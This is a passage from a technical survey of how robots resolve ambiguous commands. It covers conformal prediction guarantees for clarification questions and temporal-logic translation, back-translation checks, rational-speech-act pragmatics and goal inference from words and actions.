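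*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) has a calibrated vision-language model choose among three separate responses: carry out the action, ask the person to clarify the command, or, when the robot cannot do the task, collect demonstrations and retrain it. This addresses the gap between KnowNo's plan success and its task success, because the options in the set correspond to behaviors the robot's controller can produce, plus an explicit option for when the robot is incapable of the task.

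Conformal methods now also compete with strong language models that can decide for themselves when to ask. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 this way as a baseline for its separate uncertainty estimator. Introspective Planning's direct version, which also let the model decide, had already outperformed a conformal threshold with a much older model.

The newer methods ask fewer unnecessary questions than KnowNo, but they are hard to rank because they use different models and success levels, and many reuse KnowNo's small set of pick-and-place tasks. The help rates above come from models such as PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Today's best models are much more capable and may need less help.

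### Does a set with several options mean that the command is ambiguous?

A prediction set can have two or more options even when the command is not ambiguous. The probabilities 0.48, 0.35 and 0.17 could also come from an underspecified command, such as a request for a cola when either Coke or Pepsi will do, or from a clear request for the whisk when the model doesn't know which of two utensils is a whisk. The conformal rule leads the robot to ask a question in all three cases, but the speaker has something to clarify only if the command is ambiguous.

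When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, a weaker model, on the kitchen tasks, the average set grew from 2.22 to 2.50 options and the help rate rose from 67% to 86%, although the commands were no more ambiguous. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the letters D and E over A and B, which made its probabilities less informative. The threshold therefore produced larger sets, and coverage stayed on target, as the theory predicts.

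The size of the prediction set also depends on the target coverage and on the commands in the calibration set. If the user wants 95% coverage instead of 90%, or if the calibration set contains harder commands, the threshold might rise from 0.7 to 0.85. All three options then pass, including the one with a probability of 0.17, even though the command and the model are the same.

A single remaining option doesn't show that the command is clear, either. Suppose a better model lowers the threshold to 0.4, so that an option needs a probability of at least 0.6 and two options can never pass together. If two readings of a command have probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, the robot acts on the first without asking and, if those probabilities are right, is wrong 38% of the time. In Liang and colleagues' test, more than a third of KnowNo's confident choices were overconfident or wrong. Nothing alerts the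 person to such an error before the robot acts. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) points out that a robot can't ask for help with a failure it is unable to recognise.

These errors are compatible with the guarantee because coverage is an average over commands. Suppose that 80% of commands are clear and their sets always contain the right option, while the other 20% are ambiguous and their sets contain it only half the time. Overall coverage is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%, which meets the guarantee. Per-command coverage would require the set to contain the right option 90% of the time for each command, including the ambiguous ones. The calibration set can't establish this, because it may contain a particular command once or not at all.

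Calibrating each group of commands separately is a partial remedy, which gives 90% coverage within each group. This works well for groups that the robot can recognise in advance, such as commands about the microwave. But to calibrate ambiguous and clear commands separately, the robot would first have to know which commands are ambiguous, and the prediction set was supposed to provide that information.

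Ren and colleagues tested attributes, numbers and positions as separate groups in their simulation, which matters most for positions. "Next to the green bowl" could mean any of four sides, and a model with no further information should give each a probability of 0.25. If the calibration set contains only commands like this one, the probability threshold is low enough to include all four sides. With mostly clear commands in the calibration set, the threshold might be 0.3, and this command, the most ambiguous in the simulation, would produce an empty set.

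The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticises this assumption, and *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) avoids it by testing with a deliberately unreliable answerer. The guarantee further assumes exchangeability, which fails when the robot moves to a new kitchen or a new owner phrases commands differently. Recalibrating takes time. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label 400 examples for single-step tasks, and about four hours for multi-step tasks.

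Choosing among next steps also causes problems with commands that have temporal structure. For "check the kitchen and the lab", going to either room is a sensible first step, so the robot may ask which to visit first even though the speaker doesn't care. For "reach B or reach C while avoiding A", the first step may be the same whether the robot must avoid A throughout the task or only on the way to C. The robot then has only one option and starts without asking which reading is meant, although the difference matters later. A set of complete formulas would contain both readings from the start. Sundarsingh and colleagues apply conformal prediction to formulas, but only one symbol at a time.

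## Statistical guarantees for translated formulas

Two systems attach a statistical guarantee to a complete formula. ConformalNL2LTL, by Sundarsingh and colleagues, builds a formula symbol by symbol and reaches a success rate that the user sets in advance, as long as someone provides help when the system requests it. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) works with any translator and adds a check that either passes the finished formula to the planner or withholds it. This check limits how often a wrong formula reaches the planner.

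| | ConformalNL2LTL | SCP-NL2TL |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee at α = 5% | at least 95% of commands get the right formula | at most 5% of commands get a wrong formula that the planner then uses |
| When the system is uncertain | it queries a second model, then the user | it withholds the formula |
| Trivial way to meet the guarantee | ask the user about every symbol | withhold every formula |

Because of these trivial solutions, the guarantees mean little without the number of questions asked or formulas withheld.

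### Votes on the next symbol

At each step, ConformalNL2LTL sends the same prompt to GPT-4o ten times. It discards answers that break the prompt's rules and treats each remaining answer's share as the model's confidence in that answer. The red-box formula has 12 symbols, including brackets and the end marker, so translating it takes 120 queries.

Sundarsingh and colleagues illustrate this with five answers for the symbol after "F(" in the red-box formula. Two are pick_red_box, one is pick_red_package, one is pick_green_bottle and one is malformed. Without the malformed answer, the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. The system then uses a language model's embeddings to merge propositions whose names have similar meanings, which raises the red box's share to 75%. Merging corrects for synonyms, but it also hides the choice between a red box and a red package when the room contains both.

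As in KnowNo's tasks with several steps, the worst step sets a calibration command's score. Here that step can come from either GPT-4o or a second model, DeepSeek V3:

s = 1 − (the lowest share that the right symbol gets at any step, from either model)

The usual conformal rule turns the scores into a threshold q, and a symbol passes if its share is at least 1 − q.

The system then translates a new command as follows:

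- If exactly one of GPT-4o's symbols passes, the system adds it to the formula.
- If several pass, the system queries DeepSeek in the same way and keeps only the symbols that pass for both models.
- If several still remain, the user chooses one.
- If the right symbol isn't among them, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

The guarantee follows because q is high enough that, for at least a fraction 1 − α of commands, the right symbol passes at every step for both models. On those commands, if only one symbol passes, it is the right one. The overlap between the two models also contains the right symbol, and the user selects it when asked. On the remaining commands, a wrong symbol may be the only one that passes, in which case the system adds it without asking the user.

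With 200 calibration commands and a 99% target, q is the second-highest score, so it depends on the hardest few commands. If two commands each have a step where one of the models never produces the right symbol, q is 1 and every possible symbol passes.

### Results on 1,000 commands

Sundarsingh and colleagues wrote 1,000 delivery and transport commands, each with one formula. Of these, 365 need at most two propositions, 440 need three or four, and 195 need more. They ran ten trials per target, drawing 200 commands for calibration and 20 for testing in each trial.

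| Target | Second model | Success | Symbols that needed the user | Formulas that needed the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | yes | 94.44% | 0% | 0% |
| 97% | yes | 96.77% | 0.279% | 2.5% |
| 99% | yes | 99.24% | 0.378% | 4% |
| 95% | no | 95.33% | 3.41% | 30% |
| 97% | no | 97% | 4.03% | 36% |
| 99% | no | 98.2% | 7.43% | 36.5% |

Success stayed close to the target with and without the second model, but the second model reduced the number of questions. At the 99% target, the share of formulas that needed a user's input fell from 36.5% to 4%. The rate per symbol is much lower in both cases because a formula has many symbols and a question about any one of them interrupts the user.

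For comparison, choosing GPT-4o's most frequent symbol at every step, without help, gave the correct translation for 87.4% of 182 commands. With no second model and a 95% target, sampling five answers per step instead of ten raised the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 30% to 58%.

Each target was tested on only 200 translations, so at 99% a single extra failure moves the result by half a percentage point. Ten trials of 20 commands should give averages that are multiples of 0.5%. The reported averages of 94.44% and 99.24% are not, so the actual count must have differed somewhat from the procedure described.

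Most of the models' mistakes were misplaced brackets. For a command to go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there, GPT-4o wrote

F(monument_3 ∧ photo) ∧ G monument_3

The second half requires the robot to be at the monument from the first step onwards, which is impossible if it starts anywhere else. The right formula puts the G inside the F: F(monument_3 ∧ photo ∧ G monument_3).

### "While delivering"

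The guarantee refers to the formula in the dataset, and a footnote in the paper shows what happens when a command has more than one reading. The command tells the robot to avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering pass 4 from house 4 to office 1". Let D stand for the delivery:

D = F(house_4 ∧ F(pick_pass_4 ∧ F(office_1 ∧ put_down)))

Sundarsingh and colleagues give two formulas:

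- The dataset's label: (¬region_5 U street_4) ∧ D
- The alternative: ¬region_5 U (street_4 ∧ D)

The alternative requires the robot to make a complete delivery after visiting street 4. The label lets the robot deliver the pass at any time. In the runs below, the robot never enters region 5.

| Run | Label | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| street 4, then the whole delivery | satisfied | satisfied |
| the whole delivery, then street 4 | satisfied | violated |
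| picks up the pass, goes to street 4, puts the pass down at the office | satisfied | violated |

The last run is the most literal way to reach street 4 "while delivering", so the label is arguably the better of the two formulas. But neither formula requires such a run, so neither captures the meaning of a speaker who insists on one.

According to the footnote, the command is ambiguous and its label reflects the researchers' intended interpretation. The experiments count the alternative interpretation as wrong. The footnote also warns that translation performance may suffer if the robot's user interprets such commands differently from the person who labelled them.

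Suppose that 10% of commands have two readings, that the user means the reading the label leaves out in half of those cases, and that the system matches the label 99% of the time. The label then differs from what the user meant for 5% of all commands, so users get the formula they meant about 94% of the time. The theorem still holds, because it concerns only the labels.

The same problem occurs in medicine, where experts often disagree about a diagnosis. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) point out that calibrating on one agreed label per case guarantees coverage only of that label. In their study of skin conditions, they calibrated prediction sets on such labels with a target coverage of 72%. Coverage measured against the dermatologists' individual opinions fell short of this target by 10% on average.

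To fix this, they draw several labels for each calibration case, in proportion to the experts' opinions. If six of ten people asked about the delivery command choose one reading and four choose the other, 40% of the drawn labels represent the minority reading. A translator that rarely produces that reading gets high scores on those labels, which raises the threshold and makes it more likely that both readings pass. This takes more labelling work, and the resulting guarantee is about people in general, so it still doesn't identify what a particular speaker meant.

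### Questions about brackets

The theorem also assumes that the user always selects the right symbol when it is offered. The two formulas for the delivery command first differ immediately after U, so the user would have to choose between "street_4", which continues the label, and "(", which continues the alternative. A user who can make that choice reliably could probably write the formula without help.

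If several equivalent formulas are right, the user's job is even harder, because the theorem requires her to choose the symbol that GPT-4o produced most often among those that can still lead to a right formula.

The second model can settle an ambiguity without consulting the speaker. Suppose that both "street_4" and "(" pass for GPT-4o, but only "street_4" passes for DeepSeek. The system then continues with "street_4" without asking a question. This is sensible if GPT-4o was only uncertain about the syntax. But if the command has two readings, DeepSeek has no more information than GPT-4o about which one the speaker intended, so the choice reflects DeepSeek's tendencies. The experiments count that choice as a success whenever it matches the label. The fall from 36.5% to 4% may therefore include questions that only the speaker could have answered, and the published figures don't show how many.

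### New kinds of command

The calibration and test commands in the main experiment came from the same set of 1,000, so they were exchangeable by design. Sundarsingh and colleagues also tested the system on 200 commands about sending messages, talking with people and exploring, while still calibrating it on the delivery commands. The success rate fell to 79.5%, 80.5% and 84.5% for targets of 95%, 97% and 99%.

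At the 99% target, the share of translations that failed rose from less than 1% to 15.5%, but the share of formulas for which the system needed the user's help rose only from 4% to 6%. In most failures, the right symbol was missing from one or both models' sets. The system cannot detect when its threshold no longer suits the commands, so a robot with a new job needs a new calibration set.

### Back-translation as a score

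Wang and colleagues' check needs only the command and the translator's output, so it works with models whose probabilities are unavailable. It combines two scores, each from 0 (reliable) to 1 (unreliable).

For the back-translation score, GPT-5.2 turns the formula back into English without seeing the command. GPT-5.4 then compares the result with the command and rates the match from 0 to 100 on logical structure, temporal operators, time constraints and overall meaning. The score is

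S_bt = 1 − (average rating / 100)

A formula that the system can't parse gets a score of 1. The other score, S_sc, is 1 minus the self-consistency of five translations, so five equivalent formulas score 0 and a 3–2 split scores 0.4.

The final score is the average of S_bt and S_sc. The two should catch different mistakes, since repeated translation shows when the translator's output is inconsistent, and back-translation can reveal an error the translator makes every time.

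In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an instruction to be translated into STL states that if p holds then q holds, "and this scenario has to always hold" for the first 3 to 12 time units. The translator wrote G_[3,12] (p → q), but the dataset's label is G(p → G_[3,12] q). GPT-5.4 rated the back-translation 95, 70, 40 and 68, which gave a score of 0.318, and the system withheld the formula.

The benchmark counts this as an error that the check caught, but the instruction seems ambiguous. The label is right if "this scenario" means only that q holds, while the translator's formula is right if it means the whole if-then statement. If p first becomes true at time 20, for instance, only the label requires anything of q. The check may therefore have caught a reading that differs from the label's rather than a mistranslation.

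### How conformal risk control sets the threshold

The system accepts a formula if its score is at or below a threshold τ, which it chooses by conformal risk control. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, which extends conformal prediction from coverage to other kinds of loss, such as the share of tumour pixels that an image model misses. In a test on tumour images with a target of 10%, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

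For formulas, the loss is 1 if the system accepts a wrong formula and 0 otherwise. Withholding a formula therefore costs nothing, even if the formula was right. With n calibration commands, let R(τ) be the share of them whose formula is wrong and has a score of at most τ. The system uses the largest τ for which

(n / (n + 1)) × R(τ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

n × R(τ) is the number of wrong formulas that τ would let through, so the condition requires this number plus one, divided by n + 1, to be at most α. With 199 calibration commands and α = 10%, τ can let through at most 19 wrong formulas, because (19 + 1)/200 = 10%.

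The proof again relies on exchangeability, which makes the new command equally likely to be any of the 200. A wrong formula for the new command can get through only if it is among the 20 lowest-scoring wrong formulas in the whole group. If it were not, 20 wrong calibration formulas would have scores at least as low, and a threshold that admitted the new formula would admit all 20 of those as well. The probability of accepting a wrong formula is therefore at most 20/200:

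P(the system accepts the formula and the formula is wrong) ≤ α

Like coverage, this is an average over calibration sets.

The bound limits accepted wrong formulas to 10% of all commands, including commands whose formulas the system withholds. The share of accepted formulas that are wrong can be higher, and that is the share a user who receives a formula would want to know. If the system accepts 34.7% of formulas and errors reach the 10% limit, then 10/34.7, or about 29%, of the accepted formulas are wrong.

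Controlling that share directly is harder because the proof requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. A stricter threshold never accepts more wrong formulas, but it can raise the share of accepted formulas that are wrong by removing correct ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the loss can rise, the method can miss its target by almost any amount.

### The lowest certifiable risk

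Some error budgets are too small for the calibration data to certify. Even the strictest threshold that accepts anything has to accept every formula tied at the lowest score. If L₀ of those calibration formulas are wrong, the lowest certifiable risk is

α_min = (L₀ + 1) / (n + 1)

For any α below α_min, the system withholds every formula. Self-consistency alone has a high α_min because five samples can produce only a few different scores, and every command with five equivalent formulas gets a score of 0. On 600 STL commands, its α_min was 26.96%, which corresponds to 161 wrong formulas tied at 0. Averaging in the back-translation score breaks many of these ties and lowers α_min to 4.83%.

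### Detection, acceptance and abstention

Wang and colleagues tested STL, LTL and SpaTiaL, a spatial logic with predicates for relations such as one object overlapping another. Here, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a wrong formula gets a worse score than a right one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Logic | AUROC, self-consistency | AUROC, back-translation | AUROC, average of both | Formulas accepted at α = 10% |
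|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL | 0.655 | 0.634 | 0.706 | 34.7% |
| SpaTiaL | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.920 | 88.9% |
| LTL | 0.606 | 0.693 | 0.712 | 0% |

The average performs better than either score alone in all three logics, but it is still a weak detector on STL and LTL. The gap between SpaTiaL and the other two is partly due to the use of different translators. For SpaTiaL, Wang and colleagues used a fine-tuned LLaMA model with an error rate of about 15%. For STL and LTL, they gave GPT-5.2 twenty worked examples, and its error rate on STL was 48%.

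At that error rate, random selection could accept about 21% of STL formulas within the 10% budget, and a perfect score could accept 62%. The average score accepts 34.7%, which is closer to the random rate.

The system withheld every LTL formula when it was calibrated on all the LTL commands together, although its AUROC was slightly higher than on STL. GPT-5.2's error rates were between 50% and 65%, and too many wrong formulas shared the best scores for any threshold to certify a 10% error rate. When Wang and colleagues calibrated each difficulty level separately, the system accepted some formulas for commands with three or more propositions, but none for those with one or two. The short commands were the hardest because nearly all their errors concerned the choice or scope of an operator, where both the right and the wrong arrangement can sound natural.

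Agreement between samples was not a reliable sign of correctness. On STL, 37.5% of translations were wrong even when the samples agreed, compared with 77.8% when they were inconsistent. Back-translation helped only a little in detecting errors when the samples agreed, with an AUROC of 0.600.

Some of GPT-5.2's 37.5% error rate may come from sensible readings that differ from the labels. An older T5 model, fine-tuned for this benchmark, has an error rate of about 2%. GPT-5.2 is presumably better at interpreting English, so its much higher rate suggests that the labels follow conventions that a model can learn from the dataset but can't infer from the sentences or from twenty examples.

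Wang and colleagues tested the risk bound on STL at three difficulty levels and six risk budgets. Average risk was below the budget or within one standard error of it in all 18 cases. When they set the threshold by ordinary conformal coverage instead, the risk exceeded the budget in 13 of the 18.

### Filtering unfamiliar instructions

Wang and colleagues filter instructions before translating them to protect the guarantee against new kinds of input. The filter measures how far an instruction's embedding lies from those of known instructions, and rejects the instruction if at most about 5% of familiar ones would lie at least that far away.

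They tested the filter by calibrating on STL instructions of one difficulty level and translating those of another, with a 10% risk budget. Without the filter, risk exceeded the budget in four of the six combinations and reached 15.1% in the worst, which applied a threshold calibrated on hard instructions to ones of medium difficulty. The filter did not reduce the risk in that case at all, but no other combination exceeded 10% with the filter. However, the filter rejected 32% to 40% of the easiest instructions when the calibration set contained harder ones.

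These results are difficult to interpret because two of the three combinations with matching difficulty also exceeded the budget before filtering, with risks of 12.5% and 13.7%, compared with 9.7% and 9.4% in the main experiment. The difference in difficulty therefore can't be the only reason the risks in this test were high.

### Ambiguity that the guarantees leave undetected

Both guarantees hold only on average over commands, so a translator can meet either one without ever detecting an ambiguous command. If 8% of commands have two readings and the label disagrees with the translator on half of them, an otherwise perfect translator has a 4% error rate. It stays within a 5% limit without ever asking for clarification or withholding a formula.

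Wang and colleagues' two scores contain some information about ambiguity, but averaging them discards it. Here are four invented cases:

| Command and translator | Self-consistency score | Back-translation score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ambiguous, samples split 3–2 between the readings | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.225 |
| clear, same mistranslation every time | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| ambiguous, same reading every time | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
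| clear, right formula every time | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The first two cases have the same average, but a system should ask the speaker about the ambiguous command and repair the mistranslation. It could distinguish these cases if it kept the scores separate. No combination of the two scores can distinguish the last two cases, because a formula that faithfully captures one reading also translates back into something that matches the command.

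This may have happened in one of Wang and colleagues' own examples of an accepted formula. The LTL instruction is "if at some time (prop_1), never (prop_2)". With an alarm and a door in place of the two propositions, the accepted formula is

F alarm → G ¬open

The accepted formula got a back-translation score of 0.043. It requires the door to stay shut the whole time, even before the alarm, if the alarm ever goes off. A person who gave a robot this instruction would more likely mean that the door must stay shut once the alarm has sounded, which is G(alarm → G ¬open). If the robot opens the door at step 1 and the alarm sounds at step 3, the robot has violated the accepted formula but can still satisfy the second one by keeping the door shut from step 3 on. The filter for unfamiliar instructions wouldn't help, since the instruction's wording is ordinary.

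A question or an abstention doesn't necessarily mean that the command is ambiguous. Like KnowNo, ConformalNL2LTL may ask a question only because its models are uncertain, for instance about where to put a bracket. SCP-NL2TL withholds a formula without giving a reason, so the speaker doesn't learn whether to rephrase the command, choose between two readings or wait for a better translator.

The clearest evidence of ambiguity in this benchmark is the 114 instructions that Wang and colleagues found with conflicting reference formulas. If the translator returns the same formula each time, that formula can match at most one of the conflicting labels. Its score depends only on the instruction and the translations, so no threshold can accept the formula where it matches and reject it where it doesn't. Calibration counts the mismatches as ordinary errors. Searching the dataset for identical sentences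 with non-equivalent labels would flag these instructions for a person to review, but it would miss ambiguous sentences that appear only once.

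## Choosing a reading or a plan without asking

A robot that has found two readings of a command can sometimes proceed without asking the user. It can use context to choose the more likely reading, or look for a plan that satisfies both.

People usually rely on context to interpret ambiguous requests. In one example from *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), a woman walking towards a door says "Can you hold that door?" Listeners know she means the door ahead, not the one she has just passed, although the sentence fits both. In another, someone puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" The sentence gives no number, but the plates suggest three of each.

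Earlier words help in the same way. In a demonstration by Quartey and colleagues, a language model translated "blue one" as the proposition blue_sofa, taking the missing noun from the context. LBAP's feasibility score also uses the scene: if the robot can reach only one of two bowls, "the bowl" more likely means that one.

### What the speaker could have said instead

A speaker who wanted the kitchen checked first could have said "the kitchen, then the lab". If she said "the kitchen and the lab", that is some evidence that she doesn't care about the order. The rational speech act model turns this kind of reasoning into a calculation. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, review the model and its extensions, which also cover vagueness, irony and metaphor. It has three parts:

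- A literal listener rules out the readings that contradict the sentence and keeps the rest in proportion to their prior probabilities.
- A speaker prefers sentences that would lead the literal listener to her meaning, but she also avoids effort.
- A pragmatic listener hears the sentence and uses Bayes' rule to work back to what such a speaker probably meant.

A Stanford University handout gives the equation for the speaker:

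P(sentence | reading) ∝ exp(α × (log L(reading | sentence) − cost))

L is the literal listener's probability for the reading, and α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best sentence.

Suppose "check the kitchen and the lab" has two equally probable readings: check the rooms in either order, or check the kitchen first. The speaker chooses among three sentences, and α is 2. The first two sentences have an utterance cost of 0, and the third, which is longer, has a cost of 1.79.

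| What she wants | "the kitchen and the lab" | "the kitchen, then the lab" | "the kitchen and the lab, in any order" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen first | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Either order | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

The literal listener gives each reading of plain "and" a probability of 0.5. With α = 2, the sentence with plain "and" has a weight of 0.5² = 0.25, and the sentence with "then" has a weight of 1. A speaker who wants the kitchen first therefore says plain "and" with probability 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. For a speaker with no preference, the penalty for adding "in any order" reduces the weight of that sentence to 0.028, so she says plain "and" with probability 0.25/0.278 = 0.9.

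The pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule:

P(either order | "and") = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

The literal listener would have stayed at 0.5. The difference comes from "then" being an easy word that the speaker didn't use.

This conclusion goes against the linguists' observation that "and" often suggests "and then". The two fit together once the calculation includes a speaker's habits. Suppose that she lists goals in the order she wants them and rarely bothers with "then". When she wants the kitchen first, she says "the kitchen and the lab" with probability 0.8. When she has no preference, she mentions either room first equally often, so the 0.9 splits into 0.45 for each order of mention. The result reverses:

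P(either order | "the kitchen and the lab") = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.8) = 0.36

Kitchen first is now the better guess, at 0.64. Both speakers said the same words, so a system that doesn't know the speaker's habit cannot determine the order this way.

The prior matters as much as the speaker's habit. For "switch off the power and open the cabinet", a sensible prior probability that the order matters might be 0.95. Even with the first speaker's probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, the ordered reading has a posterior probability of 0.81. The default suggested earlier for when to add an order is based on this calculation.

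The result also depends on which alternative sentences the listener considers. If the sentence with "then" is missing from the table, a speaker who wants the kitchen first has to say plain "and", and the probability of the either-order reading drops from 0.82 to 0.47. The Stanford handout's list of the model's limitations includes the need to reason about all possible utterances and to specify word meanings by hand.

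### Learning how a particular speaker talks

A robot could learn a speaker's habits from its own mistakes. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this in a block-building game. Some instructions leave out the colour or number of blocks, and the natural inference is that the missing detail is the same as in the previous step. One simulated speaker, Pia, leaves out a detail only when this inference is correct. For the other, Lisa, the inference is wrong for 8 of her 12 incomplete instructions. The model sees the correct structure after every attempt, so it can learn which speaker's instructions it can reliably complete this way.

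In the first experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4. On incomplete instructions, ratings were lower for Lisa than for Pia, by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. On complete instructions, the speaker made no difference. The ratings of at least two models therefore reflected that Lisa's literal words were reliable but inferences from them were not.

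In the second experiment, the models could ask questions. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question deducted 5. The best policy, which none of the models followed, was to ask Lisa about every incomplete instruction and never ask Pia. Over 20 instructions per speaker, Gemini asked Lisa an average of 12 questions and Pia 11.75, Claude asked them 9.5 and 8.5, and GPT-5.1 asked either speaker almost none. GPT-5.1's ratings had reflected the difference between the speakers most clearly, yet it built only 73.1% of the structures correctly, compared with 89.4% for Claude.

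The models also misdescribed how the speakers differed, reporting that Lisa left out information more often when both did so equally. It may therefore be safer to record a speaker's habits outside the language model, for example by counting how often the order in which she mentioned things turned out to matter, and to use those counts in the calculation above.

### Inferring the goal from words and movements

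Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat a person's actions, along with her words, as evidence of her goal. Their method, cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS), relies on inverse planning, which starts with observed actions and finds the goals that would explain them.

CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for herself and the robot together, and that her instruction mentions part of it. For each possible goal, it works as follows:

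1. It computes a joint plan in which cheaper actions are more probable, allowing for some mistakes.
2. It calculates how probable the person's observed actions are under that plan.
3. It lists short commands that she might give to summarise the next steps, such as handing over a particular red key, and uses a language model to estimate how probable her actual words are for each command.
4. It multiplies the goal's prior probability by the results of steps 2 and 3.

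Dividing by the total over all goals gives each goal's probability. The robot leaves its own actions out of the evidence. Otherwise, a robot that had been standing still could conclude that the person's goal doesn't require its help.

The language model replaces the hand-written table of sentences, so CLIPS can handle freely worded commands. But its simulated speaker chooses at random which planned actions to mention, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out some reasons for preferring one utterance over another. CLIPS therefore probably does not capture the inference from a speaker's choice not to say "then".

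They tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a person wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors, and the robot can fetch keys or open doors. A typical instruction asks for "the red key" when there are three red keys. Each of 100 people also judged 15 of the puzzles. In the table, precision is the share of the chosen ways to help that were right, and recall is the share of the right ways to help that were chosen.

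| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Literal reading, most efficient | not applicable | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

A random guess among the four gems would be right with probability 0.25, so the person's movements alone reveal little about her goal. Combining them with her words raises the probability assigned to the true goal from 0.55 to 0.74. Results were similar in 25 simulated household tasks, where CLIPS assigned the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. CLIPS also corrected incomplete requests. When a person asked for one red key but needed two to reach her gem, it fetched both.

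These results come from favourable conditions. The simulated person followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes, and there were at most 12 possible goals, few enough to check every one. GPT-4V is also a very old model. CLIPS is further limited for temporal logic because it represents a goal as a set of end states. "Reach B while avoiding A" and "reach B" have the same end states, so CLIPS would need to score complete formulas to tell them apart.

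Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, prompted language models to infer the goal without the explicit calculation. They wrote 20 scenarios for the same type of puzzle, 12 of them with incomplete or ambiguous instructions. With seven worked examples and some extra rules in the prompt, GPT-4o identified the goal 85% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 80%, about the same as the 52 students in the study (80.4%). But the students had only two worked scenarios, and when the models got roughly the same information, GPT-4o scored 50% and DeepSeek-R1 60%. Each model's score covers only 20 answers, so the difference between 85% and 80% is one scenario.

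Context that seems decisive to a researcher may be less clear to others. In one of Saad and colleagues' scenarios, a person walks towards a blue key and asks a robot, "Can you go get the red key?" One red key is within the robot's reach and another is behind a blue door. The researchers intended the robot to bring the red key it can reach while she collects the blue one, so that she can open both doors to her gem. Only 56% of participants recognised her goal.

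### One plan for several readings

CLIPS doesn't have to settle on one goal before it acts. It chooses the action a with the lowest expected cost:

a* = argmin over a of Σ P(g) × Q_g(a)

Here P(g) is the probability of goal g, and Q_g(a) is the cost of reaching g if the robot takes action a now. In one puzzle, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two red doors. The blue gem and the green gem are both plausible goals, and only one door gives access to both, so CLIPS opens that door.

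An example with invented numbers shows why this can beat the best guess. Suppose the probability that the user means the blue gem is 0.6, and the probability that they mean the green one is 0.4. If the robot opens the first door, reaching either gem takes 10 steps. If it opens the second, reaching the blue gem takes 8 steps and the green one 20. A robot that assumed the user meant the blue gem would open the second door, which takes 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 20 = 12.8 steps on average, compared with 10 for the first.

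When the candidate readings are temporal logic formulas, the simplest way to satisfy all of them is to join them with ∧ and plan for the result, although such a plan may not exist. If it does, it may be less efficient than the best plan for a single reading, and that is the disadvantage of not asking. There is no loss of efficiency when all the candidates are equivalent within the environment.

Choosing without asking often has little downside. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) describes a table-setting robot with two candidate formulas, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The robot best satisfies both by placing the plate, then the bowl, and leaving the fork alone. For "reach B or reach C while avoiding A", a robot that follows the global reading, avoiding A whether it goes to B or C, satisfies both readings. If the detour takes an extra second, asking a question would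 take more time than it saves.

In the kitchen and lab example, a plan that satisfies both readings can add more time. On the map described earlier, it takes 11 minutes instead of 5, and asking a question would take far less than the extra 6 minutes.

A shared plan can also exist for readings that seem contradictory. If one candidate is F(kitchen ∧ F lab) and the other is F(lab ∧ F kitchen), the robot can go to the lab, the kitchen and the lab again, which takes 9 minutes. This plan satisfies both formulas, but it would not satisfy a speaker who wanted the rooms visited in a particular order.

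### Four ways to satisfy a weighted set of formulas

When no practical plan satisfies every candidate interpretation, the robot needs a rule for choosing which ones to satisfy. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, start from a finite set of LTL formulas with probabilities P(φ) that sum to 1. Fushimi and colleagues' translator produces a set of this form in STL. They note that their scores rank interpretations and do not measure how well a controller performs.

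Let r(τ, φ) be 1 if the run τ satisfies φ and −1 if it doesn't. The four criteria in PUnS give a run these scores:

- **Most likely formula:** r(τ, φ*), where φ* is the formula with the highest probability.
- **Maximum coverage:** Σ r(τ, φ), which counts every formula equally.
- **Minimum regret:** Σ P(φ) r(τ, φ), which weights each formula by its probability.
- **Chance constraint:** the same weighted sum, but only over the most probable formulas that together reach a probability of at least 1 − δ.

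One of their test cases works well as a robot command. "Check the room by the stairs, but stay out of the workshop" could refer to any of three rooms:

- G ¬workshop ∧ F kitchen, with probability 0.40
- G ¬workshop ∧ F storage, with probability 0.35
- G ¬workshop ∧ F lab, with probability 0.25

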